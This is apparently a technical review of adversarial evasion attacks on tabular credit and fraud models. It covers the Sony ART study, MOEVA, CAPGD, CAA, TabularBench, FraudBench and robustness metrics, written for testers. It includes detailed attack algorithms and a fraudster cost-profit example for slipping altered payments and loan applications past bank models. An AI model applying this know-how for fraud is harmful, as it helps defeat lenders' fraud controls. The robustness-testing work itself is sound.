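Suppose a fraudster can disguise a $500 payment either by changing the device and email domain, which costs $0.30, or by using a new card, which costs $20. Without review, the fraudster makes $499.70 with the first disguise and $480 with the second. If reviewers would stop 20% of payments with the first disguise but only 5% of those with the second, the expected profits are $399.70 and $455, so the new card becomes the better choice.

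A tester who uses this formula needs a realistic value of d for each kind of change. A bank could measure d by mixing altered records into its reviewers' normal queue and counting how many they stop.

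## An experiment that adds the modifications one at a time

Few studies show how much each change to a toolkit attack matters on tabular data. In an early one, a 2021 Sony study, Cartella and colleagues ran three attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) unmodified on a credit model, then added four modifications one at a time: the real decision threshold, type corrections, a norm that penalises changes to fields that people check, and a ban on changing fields outside the applicant's control.

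### The model and the 82 applications

The researchers set aside 300 of the 1,000 German Credit applications for testing. They trained an XGBoost model on 560 of the rest and used the other 140 to choose the threshold of 0.192 by F2 score.

On the test set, the model caught 82 risky applications, with a recall of 91% and a precision of 42.5%. It therefore missed about 8 risky applications and rejected about 111 of the 210 good ones. A real lender might not accept so many false alarms, so results on this model may not carry over to a more accurate one.

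The researchers attacked only the 82 applications that the model had correctly flagged. The table gives their results, with a dash where they report no figure:

| Result | Attack | 1: unmodified ART | 2: threshold added | 3: type corrections added | 4: norm added | 5: editability added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | All three | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrealistic values | BoundaryAttack | – | 47.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
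| | HopSkipJump | – | 87.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ZOO | – | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Checked fields changed | BoundaryAttack | – | – | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| | HopSkipJump | – | – | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| | ZOO | – | – | 159 | 133 | 153 |
| Non-editable fields changed | BoundaryAttack | – | – | – | 63 | 0 |
| | HopSkipJump | – | – | – | 159 | 0 |
| | ZOO | – | – | – | 37 | 0 |

### From 0% to 100%

Unmodified ART failed because it used a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.192 to decide whether an attack had succeeded. If the share of scores between the two thresholds was the same as in the validation data (24 of 40), ART treated about 49 of the 82 applications as accepted before changing anything. The 0% success rate is therefore not evidence that the search methods are weak.

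Cartella and colleagues conclude that the original algorithms can't be applied directly to an imbalanced problem. But the same failure could occur on balanced data if the bank's threshold were far from 0.5.

A 100% success rate means less for BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump than for ZOO. Those two attacks start from an accepted record, so they succeed whenever they find one, while ZOO has to reach acceptance without that starting point. ZOO succeeded in all 82 attempts, so its true success rate on similar applications is probably above 96%.

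The threshold may not account for all of the jump to 100%. The researchers also gave ZOO a new loss function and the other two attacks a better choice of starting record, but the experiment doesn't turn either change on or off separately. If they introduced these changes together with the threshold, the jump shows their combined effect.

### Illegal values

The study doesn't define the base for its percentages of unrealistic values. If the base is all 61 encoded columns, the average altered application had about 29 unrealistic values under BoundaryAttack, 53 under HopSkipJump and one under ZOO.

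On that reading, even ZOO's 1.6% amounts to about 80 illegal values across 82 applications. ZOO may have made nearly every application invalid, or only a few if the illegal values were concentrated in those. Reporting the share of applications with at least one illegal value would have shown which happened.

The number of unrealistic values was guaranteed to drop to zero, because the correction code replaces every value that breaks its type rules. The experiment showed that all three attacks still succeeded on every application after these corrections. Some records could still have been infeasible, since without upper limits the corrections would have allowed a loan lasting 500 months.

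### Checked fields and editability

Ten columns are assumed to be checked, so each of the 82 applications has ten checked fields. BoundaryAttack changed an average of 7.2 of these fields per application without the norm and 2.6 with it. The average fell from 6.8 to 5.7 for HopSkipJump and from 1.9 to 1.6 for ZOO.

The choice of attack mattered more than the norm, since ZOO changed fewer checked fields without the norm (159) than BoundaryAttack did with it (214). The counts don't include the size of each change, and the researchers don't report how many unchecked fields changed. An attack could therefore score well on this measure even if it made large changes to every unchecked field.

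In configuration 4, the attacks could still alter the four fields that the researchers considered beyond an applicant's control, such as age and credit history. HopSkipJump made 159 such changes. Each application has only four of these fields, so the changes must have affected at least 40 of the 82 applications. By the same calculation, BoundaryAttack altered these fields in at least 16 applications and ZOO in at least 10. All of these applications count towards the 100% success rate, although the applicants couldn't have made the changes.

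Freezing the four fields removed the problem without lowering the success rate. But BoundaryAttack then changed 14 more checked fields, and ZOO changed 20 more. Cartella and colleagues suggest that the attacks had to rely more on checked fields once they could not change the frozen ones.

That doesn't explain why HopSkipJump's count fell by 47. Some of the frozen fields may also have been among the checked fields, in which case freezing them would lower the count directly. The researchers name only two of the ten checked fields, so the overlap is unknown. Chance could also play a part, because BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump take random steps and they report only one count per configuration.

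The February 2021 conference slides by Cartella and colleagues make two of the three finished attacks seem harder to notice than they were. For BoundaryAttack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, the slides list final counts of 228, 418 and 153 beside reductions of 64%, 16% and 16%, but those reductions are from configuration 4. The reductions from configuration 3 to configuration 5 are 61%, 25% and 4%, respectively.

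Some successful attacks changed very little. In the published example, ZOO changed only the checking-account status, from A12 (a balance below 200 Deutschmarks) to A14 (no checking account). The researchers think such a change would very probably go unnoticed. But a bank can easily check whether an applicant has an account with it, so even a single false answer could be caught.

### The production test

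German Credit has no deployed system to attack, so the researchers used a different, confidential case for their production test. The live system gave 35 of the 44 altered transactions a lower risk score but automatically accepted only 6 (13.6%). With so few transactions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 6% to 27%. The paper also doesn't state whether the live system had flagged all 44 originals. If it had already accepted some of them, the 13.6% may overstate the attack's success.

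The study assumes that the attacker has the training data, which helps them build an accurate surrogate. An outside fraudster would probably have less data and might do worse. On the other hand, the researchers hadn't yet tried a lower target score.

The six acceptances don't test the norm for checked fields, because those transactions bypassed human review. Neither experiment tested the norm on human reviewers.

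### What the fixed order leaves open

The study tested five of the 16 possible combinations of the four modifications, so each result shows the effect of adding a modification to those already in place. For example, the norm reduced BoundaryAttack's changes to checked fields by 64% when the attack could still alter an applicant's age and credit history. The norm's effect might be larger or smaller with those fields frozen.

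Three more configurations would help, each leaving one modification out of the finished attack: the threshold, the type corrections or the norm. Configuration 4 already does this for editability. Repeating every configuration with several random seeds would also show which of the smaller differences are real.

The attacks can't be ranked by success rate, because all three reached 100% in every configuration that used the right threshold. A limit on queries or on the size of the change might have shown a difference between them. The paper gives neither query counts nor ZOO's finite-difference step, so someone repeating the experiment would have to guess both.

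Cartella and colleagues report similar results on two other data sets but give no figures. One is internal to Sony. The other, IEEE-CIS, is a public set of card payments, so other researchers could check the result on it. Zeng and colleagues later included IEEE-CIS in FraudBench.

### Later uses of the method

There seems to be no published replication of the five configurations, so the figures come only from the original 2021 experiment. One obstacle is the lack of public code. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* found none for the three modified attacks, although it counted 95 citations of the study by early 2025, the most for any finance paper in the review. Only 21 of the 61 attacks in the review had public code.

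Later researchers have mostly extended the approach or tested something else. The review describes a 2024 version of ZOO for network-intrusion data. Unlike the Sony version, it also handles relationships between columns. Melo and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind doesn't update computed columns when the columns they depend on change. *TabAttackBench* runs five white-box attacks on 11 data sets, so it doesn't retest the Sony attacks, which are all black-box.

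*AdvBench*, Biarese's 2022–23 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, comes closer to a test on real banking data. Biarese reused the threshold and the new ZOO loss on about a million transactions from an Italian bank, with synthetic frauds added. The attacker could change only a payment's amount and time. After each run of an attack, the code rebuilt the payment, recomputed the columns that depend on the customer's past payments, and scored it again.

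The thesis also reports settings that the Sony paper leaves out. ZOO ran for up to 25 iterations. Its listed step was 0.1, a thousand times ART's default, and Biarese varied the step between the two editable columns. BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump ran for up to 10 iterations.

In the black-box test, the attacker trained an XGBoost surrogate on older data and submitted only payments that the surrogate scored below 0.35. During the eight-week simulation, the bank retrained its model every two weeks, and frauds it had accepted entered the training data as genuine payments. The results therefore combine the effects of evading the model and corrupting it.

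Biarese compared the attacks with an earlier rule-based method by Monti, which imitates the customer's habits and lowers the amount if the surrogate flags the payment. These are the average sums stolen over three runs when the bank also used XGBoost, in millions of euros. The three strategies range from small, cautious payments to large, risky ones:

| Method | Conservative | Medium | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
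| Monti's rules | 2.08 | 2.18 | 3.81 |
| BoundaryAttack | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.45 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.85 | 1.63 | 2.50 |
| ZOO | 0.75 | 2.27 | 2.41 |

Biarese also tested a random forest, a neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine. Across all five models and three strategies, the adapted ART attacks yielded more money than Monti's rules did in only 12 of 45 comparisons. With the right threshold, toolkit attacks can get frauds past a realistic system, but in these tests they usually earned less than a simple method designed for bank payments.

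The comparison may be unfair to the toolkit attacks, which had few iterations and only two columns to change. Money stolen also differs from success rate, since one large payment can be worth more than many small ones.

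## Enforcing validity during the attack or filtering afterwards

After writing down a table's rules, a tester has to decide when to apply them. The tester can run the attack without any rules, discard invalid records after it finishes, or enforce the rules at every step. On one credit model, this choice changed the number of valid adversarial records from about 4 to about 2,800. CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA, three attacks built for constrained tables, apply the rules as they search. A tester can use them to check whether an adapted toolkit attack is missing weaknesses.

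### What each protocol measures

| Protocol | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | Does any small numerical change, possible or not, alter the model's decision? |
| Filter afterwards | How many of this attack's results would get past a system that rejects invalid records? |
| Enforce at every step | How often can an attacker who knows the rules find a valid record that alters the decision? |

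An attack that ignores the validity rules can still reach every valid record within the budget, so if no change within the budget fools the model, no valid change does either. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists, and an attack that succeeds only by using a fractional category value is weak evidence that a valid record could fool a bank's model.

Filtering afterwards measures how well a careless attacker would do by running a toolkit on the encoded columns and submitting whatever comes out. The result depends on the attack at least as much as on the model. PGD changes the loan amount, the interest rate and the instalment separately, so the new values almost never satisfy the instalment formula. An attack that shifts every one-hot column a little leaves fractions in every record. A filter can therefore reject nearly everything, even if the model would have misclassified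 a valid record close by.

Some testers repair the records once, after the attack. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* did this with a tool called AURORA, in a test that tried to get a CatBoost model to classify 737 malicious network records as normal. BoundaryAttack and HopSkipJump both succeeded on 100% of the records before the repair, but only on 12.2% and 48.3% after it. A2PM, a method that takes the distribution of the data into account, succeeded on 84.5%. The model was therefore much weaker than the two repaired attacks suggested. The paper lists enforcing validity at every step as future work.

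Repairing records after the attack can work. On phishing data, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that plain PGD produced valid successes for 3.3% of records on its own and 67.1% when a solver repaired its output. Adding the solver to their own attack, which keeps types and ranges legal at every step, raised its rate from 77.7% to 87.6%. PGD had a very loose budget of 100 in this test, so its records could land far beyond the decision boundary and stay there after the repair. The rules were also lenient. On bank data, rules from the same inference algorithm rejected only 7.9% of deliberately broken records.

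### MOEVA: evolutionary search

MOEVA treats the attack as three goals at once. It tries to lower the model's score for the risky class, the distance from the original record and the total penalty for broken rules. Simonetto and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and it works as follows:

1. Start with many copies of the original record. Random starting records did worse in preliminary trials, probably because the original already obeys the rules.
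2. Pick pairs of candidates and swap blocks of columns between them.
3. Change some values at random, keeping each column within its range and leaving uneditable columns alone.
4. Compute the score, distance and penalty of every old and new candidate.
5. Remove candidates that others dominate, and keep a varied selection of the rest. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three goals and better on at least one.
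6. Return to step 2 until the set number of generations is over, then look for a candidate that is valid, within the budget and on the right side of the decision threshold.

Suppose one altered application has a risk score of 0.15, a distance of 0.4 and no broken rules. A second has a score of 0.10, a distance of 0.3 and a penalty of 2 for broken rules. Neither dominates the other, so both can survive. A third has a score of 0.20, a distance of 0.5 and no broken rules. It is worse than the first, so the search discards it. Keeping the second candidate lets the search pass through an invalid record on its way to a valid one, which a strict repair after each step would prevent.

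MOEVA needs only the model's scores, so it also works on tree ensembles. Its search lowers the score without using the threshold τ, so a wrong τ can affect only the final check. The drawback is that it needs many queries, about 10,000 per record with the settings later studies used (100 generations of 100 new candidates).

In the 2021 tests against neural networks, MOEVA found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of Lending Club applications and 100% of network records, far more than the penalty-based C-PGD. Random forests were harder to fool, with MOEVA succeeding on 41.51% of loan applications, 39.30% of malware files, 31.89% of web addresses and 5.41% of network records. An older tree-model attack that ignored the validity rules succeeded on 8.50% of the web addresses and on nothing in the other three data sets.

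### CAPGD: PGD with constraint repair

CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD) combines C-PGD's penalised loss with the adaptive step size from Auto-PGD. In the version that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, each step has two parts:

```
z    = P( xₖ + η · ∇L(xₖ) )
xₖ₊₁ = R( P( xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ) )
```

Here η is the step size and L is the loss including penalties. P brings the record back within the budget, and R recomputes every column that must equal a formula, such as the instalment. The second line adds momentum. If the gradient step alone would move a column by 0.04 and the previous step moved it by 0.02, the column moves by 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.035.

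The full attack runs like this:

1. Start from the original record with η equal to twice the budget.
2. Take a step, and save the new record if its loss is the highest so far.
3. At fixed checkpoints, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss hasn't improved since then and η didn't change at that checkpoint. In a run of ten steps, the first checkpoints come after steps 3, 5 and 6.
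4. Repeat the whole run from a random point within the budget, in case the first run got stuck among invalid records.

Anyone implementing this should follow the paper's formula for the 75% rule, because the sentence beside it states the rule backwards.

### CAA and the 2024 evaluation

CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) sets aside the records that the model already misclassifies and runs CAPGD, the faster of the two attacks, on the rest. If a result is invalid, over the budget or still classified correctly, CAA runs MOEVA on that record too.

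Simonetto and colleagues tested all three attacks on five neural networks designed for tables (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME). The data were Lending Club loans, web addresses, network traffic and intensive-care patients. They attacked only the class that matters, such as bad loans or phishing pages, with an L2 budget of 0.5. The figures below are the percentage of such records that the network still classified correctly, with invalid results counted as failed attacks:

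| Data set | Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Network traffic | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

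C-PGD had no effect on any of the loan models. Neither CAPGD nor MOEVA is stronger everywhere, so CAA combines them. CAPGD did much better than MOEVA against VIME on loans but failed completely on network traffic, which has 360 relationship rules. CAA gave the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. The exception was STG on loans, where a version of the graph search that Kireev and colleagues used got 0.6 percentage points lower. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, but slightly slower on network traffic, where its CAPGD stage had no effect.

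To test enforcement directly, the researchers removed the repair between steps from CAPGD and changed nothing else. On loans, TabNet then caught 30.4% of the bad applications instead of 6.3%, and VIME caught 17.9% instead of 2.6%. Removing the repair made almost no difference on web addresses and intensive-care records, probably because the loan table includes formulas such as the one for the instalment, while the rules for web addresses are inequalities and if-then conditions, which R doesn't repair. Enforcement at every step therefore seems to matter most for tables with computed columns.

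CAA still misses successful attacks. When the attack budget against STG on loans rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of bad loans the model caught fell from 53.6% to 38.5%, but at a budget of 5.0 that share rose to 48.9%. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search could never do worse with the larger budget. On network traffic, RLN looked robust at 94.0%, but fell below 40% when MOEVA ran for 200 generations and to zero when it ran for 1,000.

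The budget may also have excluded changes of category. Example code in TabularBench, a later benchmark by the same team, min-max scales numerical features and one-hot encodes categorical ones. If the attacks measured distance on such columns, switching a category would change the input by a distance of about 1.41, exceeding the budget of 0.5. The test would then not cover an applicant who falsifies a category.

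A tester can check the adapted HopSkipJump or ZOO by running CAA on the same records, with the same rules, threshold and distance limit. If CAA finds valid successes where the toolkit attack found none, the toolkit attack is at fault. If neither finds any, it is sensible to run MOEVA for more generations before calling the model robust.

### TabularBench

*TabularBench* turned this evaluation into a public benchmark. It adds a malware table with 24,222 columns to the four data sets and attacks more than 200 models with CAA. The models use the same five network types and several ways of generating extra training data. They are trained either ordinarily or adversarially, and adversarial training includes attacked records. The software includes the data, their rules and trained models. Users can write new rules in a readable format and submit models to a leaderboard.

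Under ordinary training, accuracy without an attack did not predict robustness well. In the table above, the five loan models caught between 66% and 70% of bad loans before the attack and between 0% and 54% after it. Combining extra data with adversarial training made the two measures much more closely correlated. On loans, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. No data generator was best everywhere, but the simplest one, which mixes the columns of two records from the same class, came first most often.

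The benchmark also compares attacks that follow the validity rules with attacks that ignore them. Under ordinary training, a model's result against one kind didn't predict its result against the other. With adversarial training and extra data, the two were related for only three of the five network types. The researchers conclude that ignoring the rules makes models look more robust than they are. An unrestricted attack has more options, so it should make models look less robust, unless the benchmark counts invalid outputs as failures, as the 2024 evaluation did. In that case, the comparison is between filtering out invalid outputs afterwards and enforcing validity during the attack.

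All the malware models kept at least 92% accuracy, and *TabularBench* calls them completely robust. Given what happened to RLN with a longer search, that conclusion is too strong for a table with 24,222 columns. In 2021, MOEVA found valid adversarial examples for 39.30% of malware files against a random forest. *TabularBench* also includes no tree ensembles, and none of its attacks adapts to a particular defence.

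### Later tests on trees and foundation models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA on tree ensembles and on two pretrained models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. They left out CaFA, because its rule-inference software can't cope with the number of rules in their data. CAPGD can't attack trees, so MOEVA did all the work there. The figures are again percentages of the critical class that the model caught, before and after the attack:

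| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

XGBoost's apparent robustness to ZOO in earlier experiments doesn't extend to an attack that suits trees and obeys the rules. The pretrained models did about as badly. They predict from a set of labelled example records, and replacing some of those with attacked records raised one model's figure on loans from 9.9% to 41.2%.

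MOEVA's direct attack on the random forest understated the forest's weakness. The forest still caught 27.5% of the loan applications altered in that attack. When Djilani and colleagues gave it applications that CAA had altered to fool another model, VIME, it caught only 6.5%. A bank that tests a random forest should therefore also try valid records from attacks on other models, which take almost no effort to reuse.

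### FraudBench: one attack under four protocols

In most of these studies the attack changes along with the protocol. FraudBench, which Zeng and colleagues released in August 2026, keeps the data, model, budget and random seed the same and changes only how the attack treats the rules. It covers four data sets:

| Data set | Content | Risky records | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Anonymised card payments | 0.17% | None |
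| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
| LCLD | Lending Club loans | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid categories |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

The three model families are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages their predicted probabilities with those of a logistic regression. CAPGD attacked the neural network in ten steps, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on z-scored numeric features. Square attacked all three families.

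Enforcement comes in two versions. One repairs the record after every step, by recomputing the instalment on the loan data and by restoring valid categories on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. The other does the same but adds a mutability mask, which freezes columns such as credit-bureau records. A "valid flip" is a record that obeys all the rules and gets a different decision from before. PR-AUC summarises how well the scores rank risky records above the others. These are averages over three seeds for the neural network:

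| Data set | Protocol | PR-AUC | Valid records | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (0.433 before attack) | Ignore | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| | Filter | 0.433 | 100% | 0 |
| | Repair | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
| | Repair and mask | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| LCLD (0.308 before attack) | Ignore | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| | Filter | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| | Repair | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| | Repair and mask | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
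| Sparkov (0.626 before attack) | Ignore | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| | Filter | 0.626 | 100% | 0 |
| | Repair | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
| | Repair and mask | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

On CCFD, which has no rules to break, filtering changed nothing, as it should.

The loan result is the strongest in the study. A tester who filtered afterwards would report about four valid flips and might approve the model. An attacker who kept the instalment consistent and did not change the credit-bureau columns could flip 2,832 loans, about a tenth of the test set if the attack covered all of it.

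The result isn't evidence against CAPGD itself, because Zeng and colleagues evidently ran it with the rules switched off. They describe the attack in the first two protocols as unmodified CAPGD, but the published version recomputes the instalment at every step, and only 0.1% of their attack's results were valid.

On IEEE-CIS, the unrestricted attack produced no valid records, so filtering should have left nothing to score. Yet the filtered PR-AUC is 0.433, the same as before the attack. The code probably restores the original record whenever it rejects an altered one. If so, filtered PR-AUC mostly measures the model's ordinary performance.

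### Why the mask helps on loans and hurts on payments

On the loan data, the mask increased the number of valid flips even though it limits the attacker's options, because it made every flip valid and barely changed the total. With repair alone, 2,071 flips were valid, or 73.2% of about 2,830. With the mask, all 2,832 flips were valid.

The repair on the loan data fixes only the instalment. The attack could still raise the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts, and about 760 flips broke at least one rule. Freezing the credit-bureau columns keeps their values consistent. Changing the columns a borrower can influence, such as the loan amount and stated income, was enough to mislead the model.

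IEEE-CIS is the opposite case. Repair alone gave about 198 flips, of which 93.7 were valid. The mask made every flip valid but left only 4.3, and PR-AUC recovered to 0.412, close to its value before the attack. The model seems to rely heavily on columns that the payment system computes or stores, which the mask freezes. Zeng and colleagues also conclude that a mask protects a model to the extent that its predictions depend on columns the attacker cannot change. However, they call their IEEE-CIS mask conservative, so part of that protection may come from freezing columns that a real fraudster could change.

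PR-AUC does not show the difference on the loan data, where it is 0.105 with and without enforcement. When a fifth of the loans are bad, even a model that ranked every good loan as riskier than every bad one would score roughly 0.10 to 0.11. The unrestricted attack had already reduced PR-AUC to this minimum.

On Sparkov, repair weakened the attack considerably. PR-AUC was 0.440 with repair and 0.005 without it. Most of Sparkov's encoded columns come from categories, and the budget was probably too small to switch a category, so the attack could change only a few numbers.

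FraudBench does not include a run with the mask but without the repair, which would show how much each contributes to the improvement in validity on the loan data.

### Model rankings under Square

Zeng and colleagues also report that the protocol changes which model looks most robust. These are the PR-AUC values under Square, from best to worst:

| Data set | Rules ignored | Invalid results filtered |
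|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Network 0.109, ensemble 0.063, XGBoost 0.037 | XGBoost 0.548, ensemble 0.516, network 0.432 |
| LCLD | XGBoost 0.179, ensemble 0.139, network 0.121 | Ensemble 0.367, XGBoost 0.360, network 0.305 |
| Sparkov | XGBoost 0.109, ensemble 0.074, network 0.003 | XGBoost 0.678, network 0.625, ensemble 0.507 |

On CCFD, XGBoost came first both times.

The order on IEEE-CIS reverses completely, but this is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. For the neural network, the filtered values are within 0.003 of those before any attack. If the same holds for the other two families, the right-hand column ranks the models by ordinary performance. A bank that chose XGBoost for IEEE-CIS on this basis would then be choosing the most accurate model without knowing how well it resists a valid attack.

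Square ran only with the rules ignored or with filtering, so neither column involves enforcement. FraudBench therefore doesn't show that enforcement changes the ranking of model families, and it didn't test XGBoost against any attack that enforced the rules. The results from Djilani and colleagues suggest that XGBoost would have done badly against such an attack on the loan data, though they used a different budget and measure.

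Some of the gaps are also small. The change in first place on the loan data rests on a difference of 0.007 over three seeds. Square may also be a poor test on some of the data. On CCFD, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which may have made larger changes. If the test set is the size implied by the study's sampling, it contains only about ten CCFD frauds, so any figure for that data set is unreliable.

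### What the flips and the budget leave out

FraudBench counts a good loan that the model newly rejects as a flip, just as it counts a bad loan that the model newly accepts. Because four-fifths of the loans are good, many of the 2,832 flips could be ones that no borrower would want.

The budget doesn't correspond directly to money or effort either. For a loan amount with a standard deviation of 2,500, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 250, which a borrower can make for free. The same budget rules out giving a different loan purpose, which may also be free. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend adding budgets based on money and profit.

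The defence results do use enforcement with the mask, on the three data sets that have rules. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the mean didn't help, which is unsurprising because the attack moves each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The study reports very low figures for the ensemble, including 0.030 on IEEE-CIS, but doesn't explain how CAPGD computed a gradient through the ensemble's trees.

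A version of Square that enforces validity during the attack would fill the largest gap. The `valid_scores` function from earlier corrects each candidate before the model scores it, so the same search could run on all three model families under the same rules. The category columns would need a budget above 0.5, and the tester would attack only the risky records that each model catches at its own threshold. The tester could then rank the models by how well they resist an attacker who submits only valid records.

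## Turning attack results into a robustness score

After an attack, a tester has a set of altered records and the model's new decisions on them. Summarising these in one number means choosing what to count and what to divide by. The same attack can have a success rate of 0.8% or 100%, depending on the denominator.

### What each metric counts

Suppose a bank tests its model on 10,000 payments, of which 100 (1%) are fraudulent. The model flags 80 of the frauds and 99 genuine payments. An attacker then alters the 80 flagged frauds. All the altered payments are feasible and the model accepts every one, so it now catches no fraud.

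| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | Correct decisions / all payments | 9,881 / 10,000 = 98.8% |
| Robust accuracy | Correct decisions after the attack / all payments | 9,801 / 10,000 = 98.0% |
| Misclassification rate | Changed decisions / all payments | 80 / 10,000 = 0.8% |
| Recall after the attack | Frauds still caught / all frauds | 0 / 100 = 0% |
| Attack success rate | Frauds newly accepted / frauds caught before | 80 / 80 = 100% |

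Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point because 99% of the payments are genuine. If the attacker also gets the 99 false alarms accepted, accuracy instead rises to 99.0%, because those payments were genuine. *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) gives a similar example in which an attack corrects a wrong prediction.

PR-AUC, the ranking measure in FraudBench, is the area under the precision-recall curve. One way to estimate it is to rank payments from highest to lowest score, calculate the precision at each fraud, and average the results. If four payments rank as fraud, genuine, fraud, genuine, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. If an attack pushes both frauds to the bottom, the precisions fall to 1/3 and 2/4, which average 0.42. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC as their main measure because accuracy can stay high even when a model misses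 rare frauds.

PR-AUC ignores the decision threshold τ. An attack that lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 0.90 to 0.30 may rank the payment below many genuine ones and reduce PR-AUC, but a bank with a threshold of 0.192 would still stop it. Recall at τ shows whether the bank's decisions changed.

### Valid successes, distance and cost

Suppose that only 60 of the 80 altered frauds are feasible. If the tester counts the other 20 as failed attacks, the valid success rate is 60/80, or 75%. Zeng and colleagues also report a filtered success rate, which divides the number of valid decision changes by the total number of decision changes. It is also 75% here, but only because the attack changed all 80 decisions. If the attack had changed only four of the 80 decisions, all with feasible records, the filtered success rate would be 100% and the valid success rate would be 5%.

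*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) multiplies the attack success rate by one minus the outlier rate, where the outlier rate is the share of altered records that look unusual. For example, a success rate of 50% and an outlier rate of 50% give a score of 25%. The score equals the share of attacks that were both successful and plausible only if the outlier rate refers to the successful records. If it refers to all the attacked records, every success in this example could be an outlier, which would make the true share zero.

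Average distance can make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose attack A succeeds on 10 of 100 records, each at a distance of 0.1. Attack B succeeds on the same 10 at the same distance and on 40 harder ones at 0.5. B's average distance is 0.42, over four times A's, although B did at least as well on every record. Reporting the success rate at several distance limits avoids this problem. Both attacks reach 10% at a limit of 0.1, and B reaches 50% at 0.5.

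An attack's efficiency also matters, but *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* found only four works that set out to improve it. One study in the review divides success rate by running time, which would rank an attack that succeeds 1% of the time in 0.1 seconds above one that succeeds 90% of the time in 100 seconds. Running time also depends on the computer, so queries per record are easier to compare. The count should include queries used to find a starting record or train a surrogate.

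### How AURORA tests a model

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* used AURORA, an open-source tool, to repair altered records. AURORA also combines several of these metrics into a score from 0 to 100. The CatBoost model in the paper's test sorts network traffic into normal traffic and three kinds of attack, using four columns: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. It correctly classified 99.3% of a random sample of 1,000 test records.

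The researchers ran BoundaryAttack, HopSkipJump and ZOO in two versions. The unconstrained version left the attacks as they were. The constrained version added the repair after the attack, which rounded whole numbers and kept the largest entry in each one-hot group. They also ran A2PM. These are the results when any change of prediction counted as a success:

| Attack | Version | Predictions changed | Distance | Rate after adjustment |
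|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | Designed for tables | 89.2% | 2.05 | 89.2% |
| BoundaryAttack | Constrained | 9.4% | 2.0 | 9.4% |
| | Unconstrained | 68.8% | 147.22 | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump | Constrained | 42.9% | 4.0 | 42.9% |
| | Unconstrained | 81.8% | 147.22 | 0.12% |
| ZOO | Both | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The values of up to 247,739 mentioned earlier came from unconstrained HopSkipJump. Each connection-state column averaged more than 700, although the averages for one category should add up to 1. Numbers of this size would make more sense as byte counts, so the attack may have used a single range for all columns.

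In the targeted runs, the choice of denominator changes the score substantially. Unconstrained HopSkipJump succeeded on all 737 malicious records. AURORA reports this as an attack success rate of 100%, calculated over those 737 records, and a misclassification rate of 73.7%, calculated over all 1,000 records.

### From 81.8% to 0.12%

AURORA reduces an attack's success rate if its records are too far from the originals. For each feature, it takes the median change among the successful records, and it adds these medians to get the distance D. Numeric changes use scaled values, and switching a category counts as 2 because two one-hot columns change. The threshold for a plausible distance is

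```
T = 2C + Σ |median of numeric column j|
```

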